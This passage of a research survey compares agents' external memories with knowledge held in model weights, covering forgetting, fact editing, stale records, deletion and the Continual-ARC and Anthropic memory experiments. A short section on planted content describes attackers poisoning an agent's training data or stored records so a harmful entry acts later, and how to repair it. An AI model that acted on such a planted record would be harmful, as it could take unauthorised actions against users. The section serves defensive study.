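Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the losses were still severe. After the full training sequence with GRPO, the model's accuracy on navigation was 15.3%, below its 20.8% before any of this training. Luo and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found milder forgetting partly because they used older datasets, which may already have been in the models' initial training data. They also argue that keeping a model's behaviour on a new task close to its original behaviour protects performance on an old task only if the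 two tasks are similar.

CPO marks the weights that change most while the model learns a task and penalises later changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights instead gave a final accuracy of about 56%, almost the same as with GSPO. Forgetting in weights is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it requires information about which weights earlier tasks depend on.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot-control models learned one task after another by reinforcement learning. This depended on several conditions, and removing any one of them, for instance by switching to supervised fine-tuning, made forgetting catastrophic.

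### What an external memory can lose

Adding a record to an external memory leaves the other records intact, but many agents also rewrite or delete records to keep the memory short. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that rewrite their memory at every step with agents that only add to it. The rewriting agents still had an error message from the website in memory after two steps in 25.6% of runs, and after five steps in 0.8%. After a website first rejected an action, these agents repeated it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the agents that only added records.

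Rewriting records also removes their history. In *PACMI* (2026), a system whose language model updated records in place scored 0.42 on questions about earlier values, while systems that kept the old records answered nearly all of them correctly. *Useful memories become faulty* describes how repeated summarising can also merge unrelated experiences.

How much knowledge an agent loses depends on the model that edits its memory. *StaleBench* (2026) tested one system in which a language model can rewrite or delete old facts when a new one arrives. With a 14-billion-weight model, the system also changed facts that were not in the new information. With the stronger GLM-4.6, only 1.3% of facts disappeared from the memory in every version. The damage resembles interference, but it comes from bad edits to the text, not from shared weights.

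### Records that an agent misses or ignores

If a search misses a stored fact, the system can't use that fact in an answer and can also fail to correct it when it becomes outdated. In *StaleBench*, GLM-4.6 kept the memory up to date well when new statements used full names, and the current value came first in 95.3% of searches. When the statements used short forms of the names, the current value came first in 71.3% of searches and an outdated value in 22.0%. The system looked for old versions of a fact among the five most similar records, which often didn't include the record with the full name.

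Even when the search succeeds, the agent may not use the result. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent acted on the latest value in only 30 of the 55 episodes in which the search had returned it. Better retrieval barely changed this. In tasks that required several facts, agents still ignored up to half of them with a full transcript in the context window.

One possible reason is that the retrieved text conflicts with the weights, for example when a model learned an old fact in training and then reads a newer one. Swapping the Wikipedia store in Lewis's system changed which world leaders it named, so it mostly followed the text. But in Mallen's tests, some retrieved paragraphs replaced correct answers from the weights with wrong ones. A model that always prefers the text repeats every error in the store, and updating the store has no effect if the model always prefers its weights.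 The model needs some evidence of which source is newer or more dependable, such as a date.

The harm from following an outdated record also depends on whether the agent would have completed the task without it. If the agent would have failed anyway, following the record does no harm. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) therefore measures how often a model acts on an outdated value separately from how its results compare with having no memory.

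### How to edit a fact in the weights

A direct way to correct a fact in the weights is to calculate the weight change instead of training for it. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022 to edit single facts this way, and later extended it to many facts at once with MEMIT. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure both methods share, which treats a feed-forward layer as the key-value memory that Geva and colleagues described.

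Suppose the model should give a new name after "The president of the United States is". The editor first finds the layers on which the old answer depends, which are usually early ones. It then runs the model on the prompt and records the internal vector at the last word of the subject, "States". This is the key k. Next, with the weights still frozen, it uses gradient descent to find a layer output v that makes the new name the most likely answer. It then looks for a change Δ to the layer's weight matrix W₀ that makes k produce v while altering the outputs for other keys as little as possible. MEMIT does this for many facts by minimising

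λ₁ ‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂ ‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The columns of K and V are the keys and values of the new facts, and those of K₀ and V₀ represent knowledge to preserve. The first term is the error on the edits, the second is the damage to older knowledge, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative importance. ROME requires the edit to be exact. AlphaEdit, a later method, instead allows only changes that leave the outputs for K₀ unchanged.

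In the two-weight example, a gradient step corrected the second key's output but disturbed the first key's. The editing formula includes the first key in K₀, so it directly gives the weights (1, 0.5), where both terms are zero and both keys return the right value. A real layer stores far more facts than it has independent directions, so an edit usually has to accept more of one error to reduce the other.

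### Facts that follow from an edit

Correcting a fact should also change whatever follows from it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates this with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then give the new person's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does for a living, and should name the same sibling when a question uses Prince's full name. It should not change its answer about Prince's mother.

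*SUIT* (2025) reports scores on RippleEdits, a standard test of such questions, after 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects. SUIT is also the name of the paper's editing method.

| Kind of question, with an example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence (the new sibling's sibling is Prince) | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Fact about the new answer (the profession of Prince's sibling) | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
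| Indirect mention (the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Another name (the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson) | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Fact that should stay the same (Prince's mother) | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

The newer editing methods work well when a question uses another name for the subject, and they do less damage to neighbouring facts, but the edited models still get most logical consequences of an edit wrong. This fits the explanation of the reversal curse, since an edit changes only what one key returns.

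The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that weight-editing methods scored below 50% on implied facts in the original RippleEdits study, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. The model could then reason from text in its context window, as in the latent-learning experiments. But an external memory has a similar problem if the agent has stored its own conclusions, because correcting the original record doesn't correct the conclusions drawn from it. In the main test of *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), 997 records depended on facts that later changed, but only about 275 of them had become false, so deleting every dependent record would have discarded many that were still correct.

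### Thousands of successive edits

An agent that corrects its weights whenever a fact changes has to make edits one after another. Liu and colleagues found that after 2,000 successive edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the success rate of both MEMIT and AlphaEdit collapsed, as did the model's performance on a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative. Making edits all at once still worked with 10,000 facts.

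An editing method that ignores earlier edits can make the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that try to protect earlier edits reduce this to logarithmic growth. Liu and colleagues derived an update that gives the same weights as editing all the facts together, which keeps the total change below a fixed limit. After 10,000 edits, the theoretical limit on the change is about 10 times as large for the logarithmic methods as for theirs. To keep the edited weights reliable, their method uses information stored outside them: a running matrix built from the keys of all edits so far, and the original weights as a reference.

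The table gives its results on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, for two sets of facts.

| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the original question | 98.8% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| New answer to a paraphrase | 54.4% | 49.0% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| Unchanged answer to an unrelated question | 11.3% | 8.8% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
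| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

The model kept its general abilities and most of its edits, a large improvement on the earlier methods. But on CounterFact it gave the new answer to only about half of the paraphrased questions, and most of its answers to unrelated questions changed. The score for unrelated questions was already low after the first 1,000 edits, so the later edits explain little of the problem.

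Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editing methods that still work after 20,000 edits. These methods all keep a running average and spread of the vectors from which they calculate each weight change, and use these statistics to put new vectors on a common scale. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed this step. With the step in place, later edits worked better if the model had already received earlier ones, because the running statistics had become more accurate. They also prove that, with this scaling, if the statistics of the edits change more and more slowly, successive weight changes become nearly perpendicular, which reduces interference.

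Testing only the latest edits can hide forgetting. In examples from *HiEdit* (2026), older methods tended to lose the earliest edits after a long sequence of edits, while HiEdit's method still gave correct answers for both early and recent ones after 20,000 edits.

### Records that become false

An external memory can keep a record intact after it has stopped being true. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that uses a phone number to find a friend's payment account and stores the result. The number later passes to someone else. The stored account still matches the next request, so the agent sends money to a stranger.

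They built 700 tasks of this kind in simulated apps and repeated each one over six sessions. After the third session, they changed the database entries that determined the right answer or action, without telling the agent. The success rate of the agent that retrieved records fell from 83.4% to 18.4%. An agent without memory, which worked out each task again, succeeded 68.9% of the time after the change. The agent with retrieval also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, compared with one for the agent without memory. In control runs where nothing changed, there was no comparable fall in success.

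Every change in this test made the stored answer wrong, which is far harsher than ordinary use. If a share p of the stored answers has changed, the expected success rate with retrieval is 0.834 − 0.65p, which equals 0.689 when p is about 0.22. On these figures, the agent does better on average with its old records as long as fewer than about 22% of them are out of date. But in an average, a payment to the wrong person counts as just one failure, and a much lower share of outdated records may be unacceptable for such actions.

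Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, also found cases where an agent did worse with memory than without it. The agent had to choose the right tool for a task, follow a user's preferences or answer questions from a stream of facts. The table shows the share of correct results after the facts had changed.

| Test | No memory | All records stay active | New value replaces the old | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
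| Simulated tool choices | 0.309 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.950 |
| Tool choices with real files | 0.298 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.950 |
| User preferences | 0.837 | 0.138 | – | 0.872 |
| Stated facts | – | 0.583 | 0.890 | 0.890 |

Replacing the old value worked when the text stated the new one directly. It failed in the tool tests because the system stored only successful choices. The agent kept following the old record and failing, so it rarely found a new value to store. TEPA also counts failures as evidence. If a record has s confirmations and f contradictions, its score is

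(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws a record from searches when its score falls below 0.3, but keeps it in an archive. Under this rule alone, a record with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions before TEPA withdrew it. TEPA therefore also withdraws a record if its recent success rate falls below 34%, so that a long history of success doesn't delay the correction.

The first three tests used fixed programs instead of a language model to make the choices, so they show what happens when an agent trusts outdated records, but not how often a language model would do so. In the preference test, even the best version of TEPA did no better overall than an agent with no memory. On another set of questions that required several linked facts, TEPA scored only 0.040, because withdrawing outdated facts does not help the agent find and connect the current ones.

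TEPA needs evidence of a change before it can act. Ren and Zhang instead have the agent check a record just before using it. Each record includes the database queries that justified it and their results. The system repeats the queries, and if any result has changed, the agent solves the task again. This gave a success rate of 70.6% after the changes, and each success cost 25.7% less than without memory. The checks can still miss a change. If a record depends on which item ranks first in a long list and the system checks only the top three, an item from further down could take first place unnoticed. People also had to write the checks for these tasks. When a language model wrote them for unfamiliar kinds of task, success after the changes was 55.9%, still 19.1 points above ordinary retrieval.

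Old memories can remain useful after a change if much of their content is still correct. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) tested an agent working with a company database and found that memory raised its pass rate from 39% to between 61% and 73%. In a test where the database's structure changed, the agent's final reward was 0.565 with a memory it checked against the database, 0.500 with an unchecked memory and 0.215 with no memory.

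### Readable records can still be wrong

Some records are false from the start. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies agents that play puzzle games without instructions. An early version of the agent kept its memory as prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. It saw a bar on the screen, guessed that the bar showed a limit on the number of moves, and filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS". From then on it treated the limit as a fact. Anyone could read the note, but it didn't show that the agent had never tested the rule.

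*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term memories of two personal assistants. Among stored suggestions that the user had never accepted, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information. One assistant also kept outdated values in 27% to 47% of cases after the user had revised them. The other preserved the stated limits on where a suggestion applied in only 4% to 11% of cases.

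A link to the source makes such errors easier to find. In later versions of the game-playing agent, Wu and colleagues kept a complete log of actions and observations, and the agent wrote many of its rules as programs that it could test against the log to find wrong ones. These tests could not detect a rule that fitted every past level but would fail on the next. Such rules caused the most damaging mistakes, for example when a program contained a fixed value that was right only for an earlier level.

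Links also help only if the agent follows them. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), language models could check only a few sources before deciding, and they often relied on an outdated constraint without checking the record that had withdrawn it. Rules that directed the checks to the right memory largely solved the problem in this small scenario.

Weights provide no comparable link, because no one can separate the effects of individual examples without the full training history. A model can cite a source for its answer, but the citation is also an output of the weights and may be wrong. With an external memory, a log can show which records the model received, but not which of them affected the decision. *Operative Contexts* similarly distinguishes stored memory from the information that guides an agent.

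Correct answers don't prove that the memory is reliable either. *LEDGER* (2026) points out that two widely used memory tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, mainly score answers. They don't check whether the evidence behind an answer was current, came from a trusted source or should already have been deleted.

### Deletion and privacy

Deleting a record from an external memory is simple only if there is a single copy. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put random strings into past conversations and tested how often questioning the agent revealed them. Some versions of the memory stored the user's own words, and others stored summaries.

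When the researchers deleted the string from the original conversation but not from the summary of key facts, they could still recover it in about 20% of cases, the same rate as without any deletion. When they also rewrote, deleted or redacted the summary, the rate fell to zero. The deletion test used only 50 conversation histories, so a true rate of a few per cent could still have produced zero recoveries. It also looked only for exact copies of random strings, so it would not detect a real personal fact that survived in different words.

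Summarising did reduce the risk before deletion. With a 12-billion-weight Gemma model, it lowered the rate at which questions revealed the strings from 73% to 29%, while correct answers to ordinary questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. Retrieving six passages of the original text instead of one raised correct answers from 46% to 66%, but it also raised the share of strings revealed from 47% to about 90%.

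Chen and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that people can also extract some training examples from a model's weights. These examples are harder to delete because they aren't stored as separate records. An operator can retrain the model without the data or go back to a copy saved before the model was trained on it. If the data was used to train only a separate LoRA adapter, deleting the adapter removes what it learned, but not any knowledge of the same facts in the original weights.

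A model that has forgotten a fact, or had it edited, may still contain information about the old answer, just as Gershman's network still held what it had learned about digits. A deletion test therefore has to try to recover the information in several ways, and even then it can't prove that nothing remains.

### Planted content

An attacker can plant false content in either kind of memory, through the training data or through text that the agent stores. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a harmful record from one ordinary interaction can take effect much later, when the original context is gone. Checking only the current request won't reveal such a record.

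Repair is usually easier in an external memory if the system has kept the sources and dates of its records. An operator can then remove the harmful record and look for summaries and conclusions that depend on it. With weights, the operator may have to return to an earlier copy and repeat all the legitimate training since then. Restoring either memory does not undo actions the agent has already taken. Ding and colleagues therefore argue that a system should also record which stored information authorised each outside action, such as a payment, so people can find the affected actions and correct them where possible.

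## Written notes and trained weights compared on streams of tasks

Most of the reliability tests isolated one source of failure, such as an outdated record or a long series of edits. In ordinary work, an agent meets a stream of tasks, some new and some returning after a gap. It needs to remember how it did the returning tasks, and ideally its experience also makes it better at the new ones. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built a stream of tasks to test both agents that write notes and models that change their weights, with the same scoring for both.

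### Puzzles that return with new inputs

The tasks come from ARC, a set of puzzles François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task has a rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another, for example by copying the whole input grid wherever a certain colour appears. The solver must work out the rule from a few pairs of input and output grids and apply it to a new input. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and counting, so knowledge of a particular subject doesn't help.

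The stream has 200 puzzles, eight from each of 25 tasks. A program generates a new input every time a task returns, so an agent can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. Up to four tasks are active at once. Each one appears a few times, drops out and comes back later, while new tasks keep arriving during the first half of the stream. The typical gap between two puzzles from the same task is 5 puzzles, and the longest is 141. Every puzzle has a label identifying its task, because the same grid can be a valid input for several rules.

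The agent starts each puzzle with a budget of 16 points and no demonstrations. It can request up to eight demonstrations. Each demonstration uses one point, as does each wrong answer. The only feedback on an answer is whether it is correct. After eight wrong answers the puzzle ends, and the failure counts as using all 16 points. Suppose an agent requests three demonstrations, gives one wrong answer and then solves the puzzle. It has used 4 of its 16 points, or 25% of the budget. If it fails the next puzzle, it uses 100% of that budget and averages 62.5% over the two. An agent that remembers the rule can answer immediately without using any points.

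A low cost might only mean that the model was good at puzzles from the start. To separate learning from ability, Lenton and colleagues run every system a second time and wipe its memory before each puzzle. If the wiped version uses an average share U₀ of the budget and the version with memory uses U, then

share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀

If the wiped version uses 80% of the budget and the version that keeps its memory uses 60%, the share saved is 0.25. Zero means the memory made no difference, and a negative value means it did harm. Comparing an agent's early puzzles with its later ones would be less reliable because the returning puzzles happened to be harder. A system with no memory used 3 to 16 percentage points more of the budget on them than on first visits, depending on the model.

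After the stream, the researchers freeze the system and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. One has four new puzzles from each of the 25 tasks in the stream and measures how well the system remembers those tasks. The other has one puzzle from each of 100 tasks that were not in the stream and measures generalisation. Nothing the system learns from one test puzzle carries over to the next.

### What each kind of memory saved

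Most of the runs used Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, or the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. Both ran in prime-agent, an agent harness that lets the model run code and save notes. Each puzzle started a new conversation, so the agent could carry over only what it had saved.

The researchers also tested two simpler external memories outside the harness. The first stores every demonstration the model has paid for and shows it again for free when the task returns. The second, called the program library, also prompts the model to write a Python program that solves the task. If the program reproduces the demonstrations, the library keeps it and runs it first the next time the task appears.

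The weight-based memory was a LoRA adapter for Qwen, trained between puzzles with DAgger, an imitation method from 2011. The teacher, GLM, had read a page of expert advice on how to play, which Qwen never saw. GLM wrote the replies it would have given in situations Qwen had reached, and training made Qwen more likely to give those replies. Because the situations came from Qwen's own play, the training could also cover what to do after its mistakes.

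| What the system keeps | Qwen, seen tasks | Qwen, unseen tasks | GLM, seen tasks | GLM, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Demonstrations | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Program library | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

Qwen gained nothing from its own notes, although the other rows show there was plenty worth remembering. Even the plain store of demonstrations cut the cost on seen tasks by more than a third.

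The program library and the trained weights did about equally well on seen tasks. The difference between 0.65 and 0.57 is well within the uncertainty, and the two figures have different baselines because the program library runs outside the harness. Only the trained weights clearly helped Qwen with unseen tasks. A program that solves one puzzle exactly does not help with a puzzle that has a different rule, while training on many puzzles changes weights that the model uses for all of them.

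GLM's notes did better when the researchers repeated the whole stream. Over three runs, the notes saved an average of 0.25 on seen tasks and 0.08 on unseen ones. The small saving on unseen tasks remained when the researchers repeated the test many more times. Notes can therefore generalise slightly, though on seen tasks they saved about half as much as GLM's stored demonstrations.

The order of the puzzles made little difference. In the original stream and 12 variations, which included repeats, other orders and different budgets, GLM's notes saved between 0.12 and 0.38 on seen tasks, and its program library saved between 0.71 and 0.98. These variations did not include the trained weights.

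### Why the notes failed

GLM did write useful notes. By the end of the stream it had saved 106, including a written rule for each of the 25 tasks. But the prime-agent harness showed at most six notes at the start of a conversation, cut each one to a few lines, and chose them before GLM had seen the task. GLM faced a returning task it already had a note for 154 times, and the harness showed that note only 40 times.

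On those 40 occasions GLM solved every puzzle, using an average of 10.6% of the budget. It still requested nearly one demonstration per puzzle. Lenton and colleagues point out that a rule in words saves none of the budget if the model doesn't rely on it, or if the note includes advice to check the rule against a new demonstration. A program that has already passed its checks doesn't need that extra demonstration.

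OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had other problems, which the researchers traced in three harnesses. In prime-agent, a note disappears at the end of the session unless the agent marks it as global, and in 600 sessions the agent never did. In hermes-agent, the agent loaded its saved skills whenever a task returned, but they contained only general advice. Openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory. None of the three harnesses kept the demonstrations the agent had paid for, even though the agent was told in the instructions for every session that tasks would return and that each puzzle would start a new conversation.

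The researchers then told the agents to record anything that might help with a later task. In prime-agent, this raised GPT-6 Luna's savings on seen tasks to 0.42. GLM's savings were 0.26, about the same as its average without the instruction, and neither Qwen nor the other two harnesses had measurable savings.

More specific guidance, which told the agent to write a program for each task, check it against the demonstrations, store it and reuse it, worked much better. GLM then saved 0.74 on seen tasks, and GPT-6 Luna saved between 0.62 and 0.72 in the three harnesses. This guidance amounts to instructions for building the program library, so the harnesses could evidently store what was needed, but the agents had not worked out for themselves what to store.

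Guidance did not help Qwen when it wrote its own notes, and it saved only 0.03. Qwen benefited from notes only when GLM wrote them and both models had the guidance, which raised the saving to 0.34. A weaker model may therefore be able to use good notes that it could not have written.

The test setup may have caused some of the failures. Several of prime-agent's built-in skills, including one for reviewing its memory, did not load. When the researchers repeated GLM's stream with the skills working, it used 13.0% of the budget instead of 15.4% in one pair of runs, and 15.8% instead of 17.5% in another. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The memory search in openclaw also had no access to the embedding service it relies on.

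### How much of the gain came from the weights

DAgger depends on a stronger teacher, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn this well from its own experience. The researchers also tried to train Qwen without a teacher, by reinforcement learning from its scores and by learning from its own improved answers, but neither worked. The budget counts demonstrations and wrong answers, but not the replies from GLM, the teacher, or the computation for training. Lenton and colleagues recorded the computation but didn't score it, because they saw no fair way to compare a weight update with a long prompt.

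The teacher's help alone can't explain why weights did better than notes. GLM also played the whole stream with the expert guidance, solved 98% of the puzzles, and left its notes and programs for Qwen. These notes saved 0.34 on seen tasks and nothing measurable on unseen ones. The comparison still isn't equal, because in DAgger the teacher responded to situations Qwen had reached, while the notes recorded GLM's own play.

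Some of the training taught Qwen to use the harness, prime-agent. Before training, Qwen solved 31 of the 100 unseen puzzles without the harness but only 18 with it. About two-thirds of its test puzzles in the harness ended because it failed to write its action in a form the harness could read. After training, it solved 47 to 52 of the unseen puzzles, depending on the attempt. Of the roughly 32 extra puzzles, 13 only brought it back to its earlier score without the harness. The other 19 or so suggest that it also got better at the puzzles themselves.

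Training on more tasks helped up to a point. In another version of the experiment, one system served several users at once, each with their own 25 tasks. The trained weights saved 0.29 on unseen tasks with one user, 0.40 with two, and 0.39 with four. Each additional user also added 200 puzzles, so the improvement may come from more training data as well as more variety.

The notes may also have failed on unseen tasks because of what the systems stored, rather than because of a general weakness of external memory. The programs that generate all 400 of the original training puzzles draw on one library of 160 basic functions, such as filling cells or moving objects. An agent could in principle store these functions and combine them in new ways, but the systems in the test stored whole programs, rules for single tasks or general advice. ArcMemo, an earlier memory for ARC puzzles, stored more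 abstract concepts and outperformed a model without memory. The skills in Memento-Skills also carried over to unseen questions.

Most of these runs used fairly small models on the easiest of ARC's three editions. The weights also went through only 200 puzzles' worth of updates, far fewer than an agent would make over months of work.

### Streams of more realistic work

Lenton and colleagues describe the existing comparisons of memory and weights as scattered. Many benchmarks for learning agents never repeat a question, or repeat it unchanged. When a question is repeated unchanged, a correct answer doesn't show whether the agent learned a skill or remembered the answer. Most also test only prompts and external memory.

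*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) also compares only systems with frozen weights, but on more realistic work. Its six tasks include changing a codebase, forecasting disease outbreaks and answering questions about an unfamiliar database. Each task has a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on the task. In the database, for instance, the tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent answers 40 questions and can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Its reward is the share of queries it didn't need. Halfway through, the database changes, making some of what the agent has learned wrong.

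Their main measure also compares each system with a version that has no memory:

gain = (reward with memory − reward without memory) / (maximum reward − reward without memory)

If an agent earns 0.5 without memory and 0.6 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the entire history in its context window had the highest average gain over the six tasks, 25.4%. It gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, which maintains a written list of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run, at $62.80 for the full benchmark. Even the agents with the full history relied too much on the most recent examples.

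An agent can keep its whole history in context only while it fits. Lenton and colleagues also ran their puzzle stream as one long conversation. Two of the harnesses got worse as the text grew, and whenever a harness shortened the conversation, the agents lost what they had learned from it. The advantage of full context over notes may therefore reverse on longer streams.

Written memory can also deteriorate over a sequence of tasks. Lenton and colleagues cite *Are self-evolving agents continual learners?* (2026), which reports severe forgetting in agents that learn through their harness when tasks change gradually. *Useful memories become faulty* found that when a model kept rewriting a memory, the memory at first helped with a stream of ARC-style puzzles but later became less useful.

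Notes and weights can also hold the same kind of content. ParamMem and Self-Direction, two methods from 2026, train an agent's written reflections on its work into weights. Self-Direction stores them in a LoRA adapter. Its tests provide less evidence about long-term retention than Continual-ARC does, because they repeated each set of tasks at most three times, while Continual-ARC visited each task eight times.

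### What a commercial agent writes down

Companies already sell agents with written memories. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments with its Claude models, and *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports the results in detail. Anthropic uses "agent memory" only for knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions, and does not count changes to the weights.

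In one experiment on the database task from Continual Learning Bench, Claude started every question in a new session but could read and write files in a memory folder. The average reward of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.655 without memory to 0.838 with it, according to a Korean summary, 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). If all its answers were correct, it went from about 5.2 queries per question to 2.4. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 improved about as much, from 0.644 to 0.833.

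The notes differed by model. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 usually wrote down a rule, the evidence for it, and warnings about mistakes it had made. According to 机器之心, Opus 5 was the first to complete the cycle of recording an error, guessing its cause, testing the guess and turning the result into a rule for later questions.

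The newer models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, used a memory folder well when Anthropic told them only that it was available. Both lost most of the benefit of having a memory when Anthropic added a rule to record only failures. The older Sonnet 4.6 often didn't read its files, and an instruction to read them first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score.

This looks different from Continual-ARC, where even GPT-6 Luna needed detailed instructions. The models and tasks differ, and so does the way notes reach the agent. Claude could open any file in its folder after seeing the question, whereas prime-agent chose which notes to show before seeing the task. The instructions differed too, since the Continual-ARC guidance was to keep solutions that worked and Anthropic's rule was to leave them out. Storing only successes had failed in TEPA's tests, so an agent seems to need a record of both successes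 and failures.

Anthropic also had Claude models play Pokémon Red, a long role-playing game in which badges mark progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. It made a file for every battle, item and character, and its records soon went out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. The much newer Claude Fable 5 had earned four badges and had nine files, plus a main file for its goals and rules. It recorded plans, routes and tested strategies, and left out anything the game already displayed, such as its position or money.

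The comparison doesn't show that fewer notes lead to better play, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have done better with any memory. A proper test would give the same model both sets of notes. But the choice of content makes sense, since a note that repeats what the agent can already see takes time to read and can go out of date.

### Revising notes between sessions

While an agent is working, it doesn't know which details will matter later, so Anthropic developed "dreaming", a process that revises the notes after the work is done. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that it became available for the company's Managed Agents service in May 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled review that looks for patterns in past sessions.

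The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes a process that reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new memory. It leaves the original memory unchanged, so an operator can compare the two or go back. This consolidates the external memory without changing the weights.

A review can correct an error in the notes, as happened in the Pokémon game. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east. Claude wrote in its notes that a building on the western side was on the eastern side, and concluded that it had already crossed. It then walked off a one-way ledge that leads back the way it had come. With this note in its memory, it made the same mistake three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran the dreaming process, in which Claude compared the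 notes with the record of the session and corrected the error. Starting from the corrected notes, Claude crossed the mountain and reached the city.

This single example shows that the process can correct an error, but not how often it does. The correction was also possible only because the original record still existed. The notes alone contained no evidence that the building was on the other side.

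Dreaming can also build new kinds of memory. In the largest experiment, Opus 5 agents worked through about 350,000 internal files, totalling about 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had acquired. Over 128 sessions, the agents wrote a wiki that summarised the documents by subject and checked its statements against the originals. Anthropic then asked 25 questions and measured the share of the marking criteria that the answers met.

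| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki | up to 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did worse than search alone. Using both gave better results than either, and Claude also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. If each session used 500,000 tokens, building the wiki would take 64 million tokens, as many as it would save over 3,200 questions. For fewer questions, the main reason to build it would be the better answers, but 25 questions are too few to measure that improvement precisely.

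The benefit of a wiki depended on the kind of question. Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone on 24 questions about company mergers. More than half of these questions required information from several documents. On another legal task, where a search could usually find each point in a single document, the wiki brought no clear benefit. In a third case, the agents expanded the material instead of condensing it, turning 10 documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 68 pages and 203 kilobytes.

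Revision can also remove information. For one task about buying a company, several agents wrote to the same table of contract terms in a wiki and overwrote each other's entries. A report based on this wiki contained 41 of the 57 facts it needed. Anthropic had Claude study the failures and rewrite the instructions for building the wiki. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted its terms word for word, and the report covered more of the facts. Because Claude revised the instructions after seeing the failures on this task, they may help less on others.

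The harness can also load part of the memory into every new session, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. This part has to stay short, because it uses up context and any wrong note in it reaches every task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which lists what else it has stored and where. Such an index could have helped GLM in prime-agent, where the six notes it was shown usually didn't include the one it needed.

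### Raw logs or revised notes

An agent can avoid errors in its notes by keeping only the raw logs of its sessions and searching them when needed. Some results support this approach. In Continual Learning Bench, the full history worked better than notes, and in the tests by Omri and colleagues, a simple word search over the original conversations beat several systems that rewrote them.

But raw logs don't always help. In *Agentics*, the developer theahura (2026) found that letting agents search their past sessions had no benefit on software tasks as long as the agents had other sources of context. Automatically extracting lessons from the sessions didn't help much either, unless a person was involved. The post describes a company's experience rather than a controlled test, but it deserves some weight because the company had built a product around the idea that such logs were valuable.

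One likely reason is that in software work the code, its tests and its documentation already preserve much of what the agent achieved, so the logs add little. The logs add more when the agent has learned something it can't look up elsewhere, such as why an earlier approach failed.

Logs preserve details that no one expected to need and provide evidence for correcting notes. Revised notes are shorter and can combine facts from many sessions. In Anthropic's experiment with the Stainless documents, adding the wiki to search raised scores, but replacing search with the wiki would have lowered them. An operator who can afford the storage therefore has good reason to keep the original records after an agent has summarised them, except where privacy requires deletion.

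A survey of 435 papers on continuously running agents, quoted in Bronsdon's *The State of Agent Memory* (2026), found that the field concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling, repairing or discarding it.

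## Agents that combine both memories

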